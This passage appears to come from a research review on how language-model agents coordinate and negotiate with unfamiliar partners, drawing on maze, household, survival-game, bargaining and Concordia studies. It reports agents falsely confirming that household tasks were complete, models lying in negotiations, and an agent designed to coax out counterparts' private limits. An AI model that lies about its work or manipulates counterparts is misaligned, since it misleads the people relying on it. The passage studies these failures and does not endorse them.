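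In one task, the agents had to gather a kettle, a lamp and a backpack in the entryway and then move them to a dining room chair. The robot first announced that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid reported that it could not find the kettle, but then confirmed the move anyway. When the robot later admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid insisted that this step was complete. They agreed to skip the lamp and backpack, and the humanoid reported placing the kettle on the chair. They met none of the task's conditions, whereas silent agents had met 83% of them.

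This resembles the first and last failures in the maze conversations, in which one agent states something false and the other accepts it. An agent may stop looking for the kettle if it believes its partner, whereas a silent agent has to look for itself. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found that when sending a message used up a turn, neither agent had seen 66% of the objects and places they mentioned. Not all of these mentions were errors, because a sensible plan can refer to an object that nobody has found yet. Only 12% of mentions were of something that the sender had seen and the partner had not.

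Talking sometimes helped. In a task that involved placing a toy pineapple next to some toy food, one agent reported exactly where it had put the pineapple, and the pair completed the whole task instead of a third of it. The overall results are less precise than they look in the table, because the sample size is unclear. The paper gives 80 matched tasks for the comparison, but no whole number of successes out of 80 yields its reported rate of 70.6%. The models are also several generations old.

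### Does a different model add to the cost?

All the losses so far arose between copies of one model, so they do not measure the effect of an unfamiliar partner. To measure that, researchers need to compare mixed pairs with pairs of copies. The extra loss is the two models' average self-play score minus their cross-play score, which is averaged over which model speaks first. In the maze, o3 scored 0.88 with its copy and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 with its own, an average of 0.635. Together they scored 0.77 or 0.62, depending on who spoke first, an average of 0.695. The extra loss is therefore −0.06, meaning the mixed pair did slightly better than the matched pairs did on average.

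The stronger model may have compensated for the weaker one, hiding a drop in performance caused by unfamiliarity. Pairs of similarly strong models are therefore more informative, and Davidson and colleagues' results include a few.

| Maze pair | Each model with its copy | Together, in either order | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 mini | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.54, 0.61 | −0.06 |
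| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.075 |

These scores don't show that models consistently do worse with a different model than with a copy of themselves. Most of the mixed scores have margins of error of 0.05 to 0.07, so the first difference could easily be chance. Claude's score with its copy is artificially low because the two copies sometimes split up to explore, which the grading program counted as failure. The third pair does seem to have done worse together. The average score may also understate the drop in performance, since o3 and GPT-5 mini finished about 67% of mazes with their copies but only about 57% together.

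Mixed pairs also disagreed more than copies of the same model. After controlling for model strength, Davidson and colleagues found that copies had 40% lower odds of a disagreement. But disagreement can help. Grok 3 Mini challenged a partner's mistaken claim about the map, compared what each of them could see, and got the pair moving again.

Sun and colleagues tested only three mixed pairings, all of which included the weak GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, so pairing lowered its score by about 0.06. It averaged 0.731 with GPT-4.1 nano, a further drop of 0.20. That further drop combines the effects of the partner's weakness and its unfamiliarity, which the experiment can't separate. The mixed score was still above 0.642, the average of the two models' scores with their own copies, and the other two pairings showed the same pattern. These results don't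 suggest the sudden collapse that self-play reinforcement learning agents show with unfamiliar partners.

### Who speaks first

Which agent spoke first made a large difference when o3 was paired with GPT-4.1 mini. When o3 spoke first, it set out a clear coordinate system, and GPT-4.1 mini adopted it. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style and planned only a move or two ahead. A convention set in the first message can therefore persist even when the other agent could have set a better one.

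Davidson and colleagues used this to develop a remedy they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a cheaper model takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote that message, so it could not have supplied the solution. It helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking before it joined.

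The remedy is practical because a developer can choose its own agent's opening message without controlling the partner. But after the handover, both agents were copies of the same weak model. The test therefore shows that a clear opening helps such a pair, but not how well it works when the two weaker models differ.

### Longer tasks and mixed teams

The best evidence of an extra difficulty comes from a longer task. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Alem, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target at the same time, or one agent to promptly finish what another started. The researchers report separate scores for these coordinated jobs and for ordinary progress, both as percentages of the maximum reward.

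Communication helped here. On the hardest setting, teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro copies scored 17.5% on coordination with messages and 5.3% without. For the smaller Gemma 4 31B, removing messages lowered the score from 8.8% to 3.8%. Removing messages affected ordinary progress much less. Agents used their messages to choose shared targets and agree on who would act and when. The results probably differ from PARTNR's partly because the tasks differ. Silent household robots can often finish a job separately, while agents who must strike the same rock together need some way to arrange it. Communication also helps in GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource and overuse it more when they cannot talk.

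Tessera and colleagues then built six teams from different models and compared each team's scores with the average its members got when playing with copies of themselves. Every mixed team coordinated worse. The average drop was 3.3 percentage points, roughly a third of the baseline average of about 9.6%. Five of the six made slightly more ordinary progress, which offset much of the loss in the total score, so the problem would have been hard to see from total scores alone.

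Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole loss. If a job needs all three agents, one weak member can make the team fail, so a mixed team will score below the average of its members even if they understand each other perfectly. Roles also affect the score. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after the researchers rotated the roles to make it the miner, compared with a baseline of 11.9%.

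GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B scored 4.2%, 8.8% and 7.2% when each played with copies of itself, but about 3.7% when they played together. This result is harder to explain by the models' weakness alone, and it is consistent with their habits clashing. However, it comes from only ten games, and the difference from GPT-5.4's own score is well within the margin of error.

Alem also includes reinforcement learning agents. After a billion steps of practice, the best of them scored 17.6% on the hardest coordination setting, almost the same as Gemini without any practice. But those agents played only with the teammates they had trained with, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of agent's score would drop more with an unfamiliar partner.

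## How do they bargain with counterparts they do not know?

The agents in the maze and household tasks wanted the same outcome, but bargaining is a mixed-motive situation, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer and a seller both want a deal, but each wants better terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees, one agent suggested $75 for an old folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65.

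The $65 price came from the convention of splitting the difference, rather than from anything about the bike. Bargaining relies on several other conventions. A counter-offer should move towards the other side, "deal" should end the haggling, and an offer should look fair enough to avoid giving offence. Even a purely selfish agent needs to know these conventions, because a stranger can walk away if they think the agent is bargaining in bad faith.

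### What counts as a good deal

A party's reservation value is what it gets if the negotiation fails. Suppose a recruiter and a job candidate are negotiating salary and start date. A high salary is worth 60 points to the candidate and 0 to the recruiter, and a medium salary is worth 30 to the candidate and 15 to the recruiter. A June start is worth 0 to the candidate and 60 to the recruiter, a July start 15 and 30, and an August start 30 and 0. Each side has an alternative worth 25 points, which is its reservation value.

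| Deal | Candidate's points (gain) | Recruiter's points (gain) | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium salary, July | 45 (+20) | 45 (+20) | 40 |
| High salary, June | 60 (+35) | 60 (+35) | 70 |
| High salary, July | 75 (+50) | 30 (+5) | 55 |
| Medium salary, August | 60 (+35) | 15 (−10) | 25 |

A party's gain is its points minus its reservation value, and the joint gain is the sum of the two parties' gains. Meeting in the middle on both issues produces a joint gain of 40. If each side instead gives way on the issue it cares less about, the joint gain is 70 and both do better. That deal is Pareto-efficient, because no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. A Pareto-efficient deal can still be very lopsided. A high salary with a July start is also efficient, but the candidate gets 50 of the 55 points gained. The deal in the last row gives the recruiter less than its reservation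 value, so the recruiter would do better with no deal.

If a failed negotiation counts as a gain of zero, then

average gain = deal rate × average gain per deal

A high deal rate is not enough to show that an agent bargains well with strangers. A stubborn agent can do badly by losing deals, but a trusting agent can reach a deal with every stranger and still do badly, because its counterparts take most of the joint gain or push it below its reservation value.

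### Two training histories, one game

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game that other researchers later used to train language models. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. They exchange messages, then separately record what they agreed. If the records conflict or they reach no agreement, both score zero.

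Researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They tried to improve it in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for the points it won in practice conversations. The other was planning, in which it drafted ten messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result.

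When both agents kept learning during reinforcement learning, their messages drifted away from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore let only one agent learn, with the original imitation agent as its partner, and regularly mixed in more training on the human dialogues. They then tested each version with the imitation agent and with people, who believed they were talking to another person.

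| Agent | Average score with imitation agent | Average score with people | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The agent with both improvements scored 8.3 with the partner it had practised on, but with people it scored 4.6, no better than the imitation agent it was meant to surpass. It won better terms in the deals it made, but it made far fewer of them. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation agent eventually gave in, while people often preferred to leave with nothing. It also opened some messages with "deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. People also scored lower with this agent, averaging 4.2 points compared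 with 5.8 with the imitation agent.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, started from GPT-3.5, a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of human text. In their main experiments they gave it no example negotiations. Two copies played 500 games, the researchers kept the transcripts with above-average scores, and they trained the model on those. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also varied how far the players' interests conflicted. If a player's items are worth X to it and the partner's items are worth Y to the partner, the player's reward was

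X + λY

Setting λ = 0 gives the original game. With λ = 1, the players share one score of up to 19, and with λ = −1, each player gains only when the other loses. Paid online workers then played 1,175 games with the models in the λ = 0 and λ = 1 versions.

| Version and partner | Score before training | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
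| Original game, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Shared score, own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Shared score, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The deal rates after training come from the tenth round, but the score of 11.6 is a peak from an earlier round. Results with people declined after that peak.

Before training, GPT-3.5 could hardly play the game. It mentioned items that did not exist, lost track of what the items were worth to it, and rarely recorded a division that matched its partner's. People helped it by suggesting what each side should propose when the score was shared, but they had much less reason to help when they were competing with it, and its average score in that setting was 0.8. A capable stranger can make up for an agent's weaknesses, but the agent cannot count on that help when their interests conflict.

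Training carried over to people much better than it had in 2017. In the original game, the model's score fell only from 5.8 with a copy of itself to 4.9 with a person. Almost all the improvement with people came from reaching more deals, not from bargaining better, since scores in the games that ended in a deal did not rise as training went on. The model had learned to follow the rules and to keep its proposals consistent with the conversation. The share of its messages that were false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%.

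The trained model still achieved less joint gain with people than with its copy. In the shared-score game, about 98% of its deals with the copy were Pareto-efficient, compared with about 59% of its deals with people.

When the players' interests were directly opposed, self-play taught the model a private convention of recording what its partner should receive instead of what it would take itself. Two copies that both do this still produce compatible records, so training rewarded the habit. A partner who follows the rules correctly records their own share, and the two records don't match. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without an agreement. The language model failed in the same way as the self-play agents with their lamp codes, despite all the text it had been trained on.

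### What pretraining contributed

GPT-3.5 had already learned language through pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text, before it played any games. Liao and colleagues could therefore train it on its own conversations without the drift that had forced Lewis and colleagues to freeze one partner. They suggest that a model trained on the writing of many people may behave like a varied group of partners when it plays with itself. They also say that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to its own habits. Their experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

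Pretraining did not clearly produce a better bargaining partner than human examples did. The 2017 imitation agent had no general pretraining, yet it reached deals with people as often as the trained GPT-3.5 did (76.5%) and scored almost as much (4.7 versus 4.9). Liao and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original human games, and that version scored 4.8 with people before any self-play. In this game, pretraining seems mainly to have replaced the human negotiations that the older agent needed.

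The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, training methods and participants. Liao and colleagues paid their workers for every point, which gives people a reason to accept a mediocre deal, whereas Lewis and colleagues offered a bonus only for a perfect score when they collected their dialogues. A clean test would put the same network through the same self-play with and without pretraining. More capable models also need less training on the game. GPT-4 averaged 4.3 playing a copy of itself in the original game without any such training, more than ten times GPT-3.5's starting score.

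### Different models at one table

Early tests of language models as negotiators are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues used negotiation to measure how well models act as agents, NegotiationArena compared four models, and Abdelnabi and colleagues ran multi-party games with greedy or hostile players. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses, in more than 25,000 negotiations between models. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds without seeing each other's values or reservation values.

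In a job-offer exercise, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. GPT-5 pairs achieved an average of 96% of the largest possible joint gain, Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 75%, compared with 87% for pairs of trained business students. A scaffold that tracked what the counterpart seemed to want and planned each round raised Opus to 90% and Gemini to 86% but barely changed GPT-5's result.

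When different models met in three other exercises, most negotiations ended in a deal. Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 96.5% of its negotiations and GPT-5 in 96.1%, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78.9% for ERNIE 4.5. ERNIE missed more deals than any other model and also had the worst record of respecting its reservation value, accepting deals it should have refused about 5% of the time. These figures probably overstate how well language models in general negotiate, because Zhu and colleagues first removed models that could not complete a negotiation or walk away when no acceptable deal existed.

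The results do not show how much joint gain a model loses when it faces an unfamiliar model instead of a copy of itself. One exercise measured joint gain between copies, while the others mainly ranked models by how much of the gain they took from each other. Any difference between the two sets of results could come from the change of task as well as the change of partner.

An AI judge found that Grok 4 lied in about 11% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in about 40%. Models that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share of the joint gain, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. A one-standard-deviation advantage in reputation for fair dealing, also scored by an AI judge, was associated with a share 1.8 points smaller. These are correlations, and the effects are small, but they suggest that a model that takes a stranger's statements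 at face value will tend to do worse.

Models often lied more when price was the only issue, as in an exercise where a homeowner haggles with a contractor. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23% in exercises with several issues and 50% in a price negotiation. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check, and negotiators have few other arguments to make about price.

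Speaking first was also a disadvantage there. The statistical model implies that if two equally skilled negotiators bargained over a price in otherwise equal roles, the one that spoke first would get about 46% of the gain. In the maze, a clear opening message helped both agents because they had the same goal, but a bargainer's opening message can reveal information that the other side uses against it.

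Zhu and colleagues also had business students negotiate with GPT-5.

| Exercise | Sessions | Ended in a deal | GPT-5's share of joint gain | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a property | 89 | 92.1% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Job offer with several issues | 55 | 92.7% | 46.2% | 53.8% |

The shares come from balanced subsets of 68 and 40 sessions. GPT-5 reached agreement with people about as often in both exercises, but it took significantly more than half of the gain only in the price negotiation. The students were always the sellers in that exercise, so their role may explain part of the gap. In the job exercise, the students had just received coaching on that kind of negotiation, and their small lead could be due to chance. Unlike the hard bargainers of 2017, GPT-5 could press for a good price without driving many people away.

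### Warm agents and hard bargainers

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran the largest test of bargaining between strangers, a competition with 278 entrants from more than 40 countries (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Entrants wrote instructions for an agent, which then negotiated with every other agent over a rental contract, a job and the price of a chair, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The agents all used the same underlying model, so their counterparts were unfamiliar only in their instructions.

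GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and pushing one's own interests). Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals, though they earned slightly less per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms per deal.

Regression tables in an earlier draft of the paper show that, in the multi-issue negotiations, moving from no warmth to full warmth raises the predicted deal rate from about 57% to 73%. It lowers the points earned per deal by about 3%, but raises average points over all negotiations by about 22%, mainly because fewer negotiations fail.

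The same tables imply that only 68% of price negotiations and 69% of multi-issue ones ended in a deal, well below the rates in PieArena. The joint value of the multi-issue deals varied little, with a standard deviation of about 2% of the average, so the large losses came from failing to reach a deal.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that dominance also makes deadlock more likely, but their evidence for this is weaker. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often failed, but dominance itself had no significant effect except on the value an agent claimed for itself. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it.

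One entry exploited its counterparts by sending messages designed to make them disclose their private limits, then pressing them for terms close to those limits. It was among the best at claiming value, which it could do only by closing deals, so a counterpart that gave away its limit and then signed would count as a success in any tally of agreements. But the counterparts' ratings of the experience placed this entry in the bottom 12% of agents. The counterparts were vulnerable because models follow instructions readily. A person would probably have recognised the request as improper and refused.

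Agents could do well without exploiting their counterparts. The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations had been instructed to analyse both sides' priorities before making an offer and to keep that analysis hidden. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and received the second-highest ratings from its counterparts. The counterparts were AI agents, but their ratings correlated moderately with human judgments in a separate check.

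### When one side has the stronger agent

People who delegate their bargaining may end up with agents of very different ability. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, Jiaxin Pei warns that stronger agents can exploit weaker ones and cost the weaker agents' users money. Anthropic tested this in its trial market. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

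In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In runs with both Opus and Haiku agents, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Haiku sold a folding bike for $38 in one run, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65 in another.

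The lower price moves money from the seller to the buyer without changing their joint gain. A missed sale can reduce the joint gain, because the item stays with someone who values it less than a possible buyer does. The deals Haiku users missed may therefore be the more wasteful part of their disadvantage, although Opus agents may have made some of those trades instead.

The employees barely noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Someone who sees only a completed sale at a plausible price cannot easily tell that a better agent would have got more, so satisfaction surveys are a poor check for exploitation.

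Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sale prices or the chance of a sale after Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In the competition, by contrast, instructions to be dominant did win better terms. The market had only 69 participants, all colleagues, so a modest effect could have been missed. Its sellers could also wait for another buyer, while the competition paired agents one against one.

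Every agent in the trial was a Claude model, so it measured the effect of unequal strength but not the effect of meeting another company's model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses supply-chain bargaining to separate the effects of a model's capability, provider and prompt, and compares the outcomes with what game theory predicts for fully rational firms. But the buyers and suppliers receive different prompts, so how they divide the gain reflects those instructions as well as any tendency of the models.

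## Do they cooperate with strangers in simulated social situations?

Besides bargaining, people dealing with strangers may persuade a group to change its plans, decide whether to join a strike, or pressure someone who breaks a promise. Researchers can simulate such situations with Concordia, a software framework from Google DeepMind. In a 2024 contest that used Concordia, 25 teams entered agents that had to cooperate with partners the teams had never seen.

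### How Concordia works

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced the Concordia framework in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. Concordia resembles a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what their characters try to do and a storyteller, the game master, decides what happens. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) names these games as the inspiration for Concordia.

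An agent in Concordia states its attempted action in ordinary English. The game master, which is also a language model, decides whether the attempt succeeds, describes the resulting event, and tells each agent what it can observe. According to *Doing Things with Words* (2025), the game master also advances the clock and updates the variables that the simulation must track exactly. The agents add their observations to memory and decide what to try next.

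*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the contest's results and includes excerpts from its logs. In one, an agent playing a fruit merchant called Maeve asks one and a half coins each for some bruised apples. She calls an offer of one coin "a bit low" and splits the difference by proposing one and a quarter. The price of the folding bike in Anthropic's market was settled the same way.

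Agents write freely, so they can try things the designers never listed as options, but this freedom adds sources of error. In the contest, a language model also converted the outcomes into scores, so an agent could lose points because the game master or the scorer misread a sensible action.

### Strangers in the minority and in the majority

The contest took its design from Melting Pot, a collection of game-like worlds for testing reinforcement learning agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test into two parts. The substrate is the physical situation, including the map, the objects and the rules of movement. The background population is the other agents in it. Developers may train their agents in the substrate but not with the background population, so the agents first meet these partners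 in the test.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers made these partners for the 2023 contest. They rewarded each program for a chosen kind of behaviour and then combined the learned behaviours with simple scripts. In Clean Up, players eat apples that grow only while a shared river is clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. One background program, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning.

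The tests have two modes. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent form the majority and a few strangers join them. This tests whether the group can absorb newcomers and keep cooperating even if a newcomer doesn't. In visitor mode, the tested agent is in the minority and has to work out how the group behaves and fit in. In a group of five with one stranger, each tested agent's partners are three copies of itself and the stranger, while a lone visitor's partners are all strangers.

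An agent can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose training on Clean Up produces some agents that always clean and others that always eat. They do well together, but if a few are picked at random for the test, they may all be eaters, and the river fills with waste. Trivedi and colleagues therefore expect agents that divide their own time between cleaning and eating to be more reliable. They also point out that one greedy visitor may do little harm to a large group, while a majority of greedy residents can ruin it.

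Melting Pot tests agents in a familiar substrate. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain in *Melting Pot 2.0* that this isolates how well agents generalise to new individuals. The Concordia contest's organisers, by contrast, changed the time, the place and the number of players as well as the partners between development and final testing. A low final score could therefore come from the unfamiliar setting, the unfamiliar partners or both.

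### An evening at the pub

In one of the contest's situations, a group of friends must decide which pub to visit. They want to be together but have different favourites, and they can talk beforehand. A pub may be closed, and perhaps only some of the friends will know.

A simplified version has four friends and two pubs, the Fox and the Crown. Each friend earns 1 point for every other friend at the same pub, plus half a point for being at their own favourite. Ana, the tested agent, prefers the Crown. In visitor mode, her three friends are background players who insist on the Fox. Ana earns 3 points if she joins them and half a point if she goes to the Crown alone, so to score well she has to notice that they won't move and give way.

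In resident mode, three copies of the tested agent prefer one pub, the Crown, and a stranger always goes to another, the Fox. The copies earn 3 points each if they all join the stranger and 2.5 each if they all go to the Crown. If one joins the stranger and the other two go to the Crown, the first earns 1 point and the other two earn 1.5 each. The copies therefore have to coordinate with each other as well as respond to the stranger, and agreeing with each other affects their scores more than which pub they choose.

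Now suppose the Fox is closed and only Ana knows. Giving way would be a mistake, so she has to change the minds of three people who are set on going there. An agent that has only learned to be agreeable would do badly here, though it would have done well on the first evening.

The other four situations also mix shared and private interests. Merchants haggle over fruit. Workers decide whether to strike, knowing that a strike succeeds only if enough of them join and that anyone who keeps working still gets paid. The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers' support. Contestants on a reality show discuss strategy and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

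The background players copied common human patterns, such as naive generosity, stubbornness, and cooperating only with those who cooperate. Most of the test scenarios rewarded cooperation, but the organisers included some uncooperative partners to check that agents would not be exploited.

### What the contest found

Every entry ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams supplied only the scaffold. This kept richer teams from winning by using a better model. It also means the agents were unfamiliar to one another mainly because their scaffolds differed, as in the large negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues.

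The final test used 14 scenarios that entrants had not seen. Smith and colleagues put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The average score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, which means that agents got a little less than halfway from the worst possible result to the best. It is not the percentage of the time that they cooperated. In most scenarios, the average was below half of the maximum, but in one it was close to 90%. Part of the shortfall may have been unavoidable, because an agent cannot always get the best possible result from a partner who refuses to cooperate.

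Comparing the entries with the organisers' baseline, called the "rational agent", is more informative. Only five entries did clearly better than it, and most of the others did about as well or significantly worse. The contest ranked agents by Elo rating, the system used in chess, and even the top entry had only a modest lead over the baseline, with 1588 points to 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a 111-point gap means the higher-rated player wins about 65% of the time.

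Before the contest, the organisers labelled the situations with the social skills they seemed to require. A need for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. An ability to persuade also distinguished the best entries from the baseline.

These labels are a rough guide to what went wrong, because some apply to only one situation. In the published list, only the reality show has the label for following conventions, and only the pub situation has the one for coordination. If agents struggled with the reality show for another reason, such as the arithmetic of its games, the analysis could partly attribute this to a poor grasp of conventions. Testing the same skill in several unrelated situations would help to separate the effect of the skill from that of the situation.

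Judging by the logs, many failures seem to have had simpler causes. Agents lost track of the task, acted selfishly, or did not follow the strategy in their code. Entrants often found that an agent said one thing and then did another. For example, an agent that agrees to meet a friend at the Fox and then goes to the Crown would lower the coordination score, but the problem may be a small model's memory rather than its understanding of other people.

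### A different winner against different strangers

The five best entries and the rational agent then played each other, and the order changed.

| Agent | Elo with held-out partners | Elo among the finalists | What its scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 | Picks one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | Builds a model of the situation and the other agents before acting |
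| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 | Considers others' states of mind and avoids risk |
| CGCAL | 1564 | 1561 | Looks for common ground while tracking its own expected profit |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 1533 | Scores each action for possible loss and picks the lowest |
| Rational agent | 1477 | 1459 | Baseline |

MegaMind ranked first with the organisers' partners but last among the finalists. Its Elo rating was slightly below the baseline's, but MegaMind was fourth and the baseline last by three other ranking methods. CGCAL ranked first by all four methods, after placing fourth by Elo in the earlier round.

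The two columns have different reference groups, so a lower number in the second does not by itself mean that an agent got worse. The changes in order are more informative. A scaffold that counters its opponents may do well with background players who follow simple patterns but have more trouble with agents that are also adapting. Smith and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the first five ratings were so close that some reordering would be expected by chance. Still, it is hard to measure how good an agent is with strangers using a single ranking when the result depends on who the strangers are.

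Some teams designed their entries around the structure of the test. An entry called Sherlock tried to detect copies of itself and chose its strategy based on whether it found any. Secret AIgent also tried to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them. This approach is reasonable for resident mode, but it does little to help an agent understand a stranger. Both entries finished below the baseline.

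### Scaffolds that fit known partners

Several entrants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds may have overfitted, meaning they suited the practice scenarios too closely to work well elsewhere.

Agents can overfit to their practice partners even though nobody retrained Gemma 2. During development, a team could submit an agent once a day and receive a score. A team might add the instruction "agree with whoever speaks first", see its score rise because the practice partners usually suggest good plans, and keep the instruction. It would then do harm when a new partner suggested a bad plan. People can fit an agent to its partners by editing prompts, much as a learning algorithm gradually does in self-play training, and the contest's 878 submissions gave them many chances to do so.

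The drop has other possible explanations. Entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which made it harder to compare scores with earlier ones. The final test also added uncooperative partners. A team that submits many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one has usually picked a version that was partly lucky, so its next score will tend to be lower even if nothing else changes. Smith and colleagues report the drop only from entrants' accounts and do not give its size.

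A better test would run the final agents with both old and new partners in each of the old and new settings. If the score fell only when the partners changed, the scaffold was probably overfitted to the old partners.

In the 2023 Melting Pot reinforcement learning contest, 8 of 23 teams beat the best existing baseline on the held-out scenarios, but some did so with hand-written rules. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-examined the results in *Beyond the high score* and found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation. The winner used rules tailored to particular worlds. Hand-written rules can make a good partner, but winning with them is weak evidence that an agent can learn what a stranger is like.

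The two contests don't show which kind of agent is better with strangers. In Melting Pot, a score of 1 means that an agent matched the best baseline, while in Concordia it means that the agent got the best result theoretically possible, so an average of 0.426 in one can't be compared with any score in the other.

### The same partners for both kinds of agent

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) trained a reinforcement learning agent and compared it with a GPT-4 agent in the same Melting Pot worlds, with the same held-out partners. They also compared the GPT-4 agent with a second reinforcement learning agent, using scores that Agapiou and colleagues had already published. The GPT-4 agent, also called Hypothetical Minds, knew the rules but not which partner it would meet.

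Its scaffold turns guessing about a partner into a routine. GPT-4 reads a record of what the partner has done and writes a hypothesis in words, such as "this player always defects". It then uses each hypothesis to predict the partner's next move. If r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, the scaffold updates the hypothesis's value V by

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Once V passes 0.7, the agent plans as if the hypothesis were true. If V starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring it to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the agent stops relying on the hypothesis. The agent can therefore adapt quickly if its partner changes strategy.

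In the cooperative test, two cooks make tomato soup in a divided kitchen. Each side is close to some of the things they need and far from others, so the cooks do best if they specialise. The partners ranged from a skilled cook to one who did nothing useful.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628 | 403 | 244 | 22 |
| Semi-skilled | 499 | 456 | 86 | 37 |
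| Unhelpful | 427 | 293 | 0 | 62 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. Cross and colleagues used it to train agents alongside copies of the same network. OPRE, the agent with the previously published scores, uses a more specialised method that learns different responses to other agents' behaviour. PlanReAct is a GPT-4 agent with the same basic scaffold but without the routine for testing hypotheses.

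PPO's scores suggest that its cooperation was brittle. It had learned to do one half of the work, which was useful with a skilled partner but worthless with one who didn't do the other half. Both GPT-4 agents did the work that such a partner left undone. PlanReAct's scores show that the advantage over reinforcement learning did not depend on the hypothesis routine, although the routine helped a great deal with the skilled partner.

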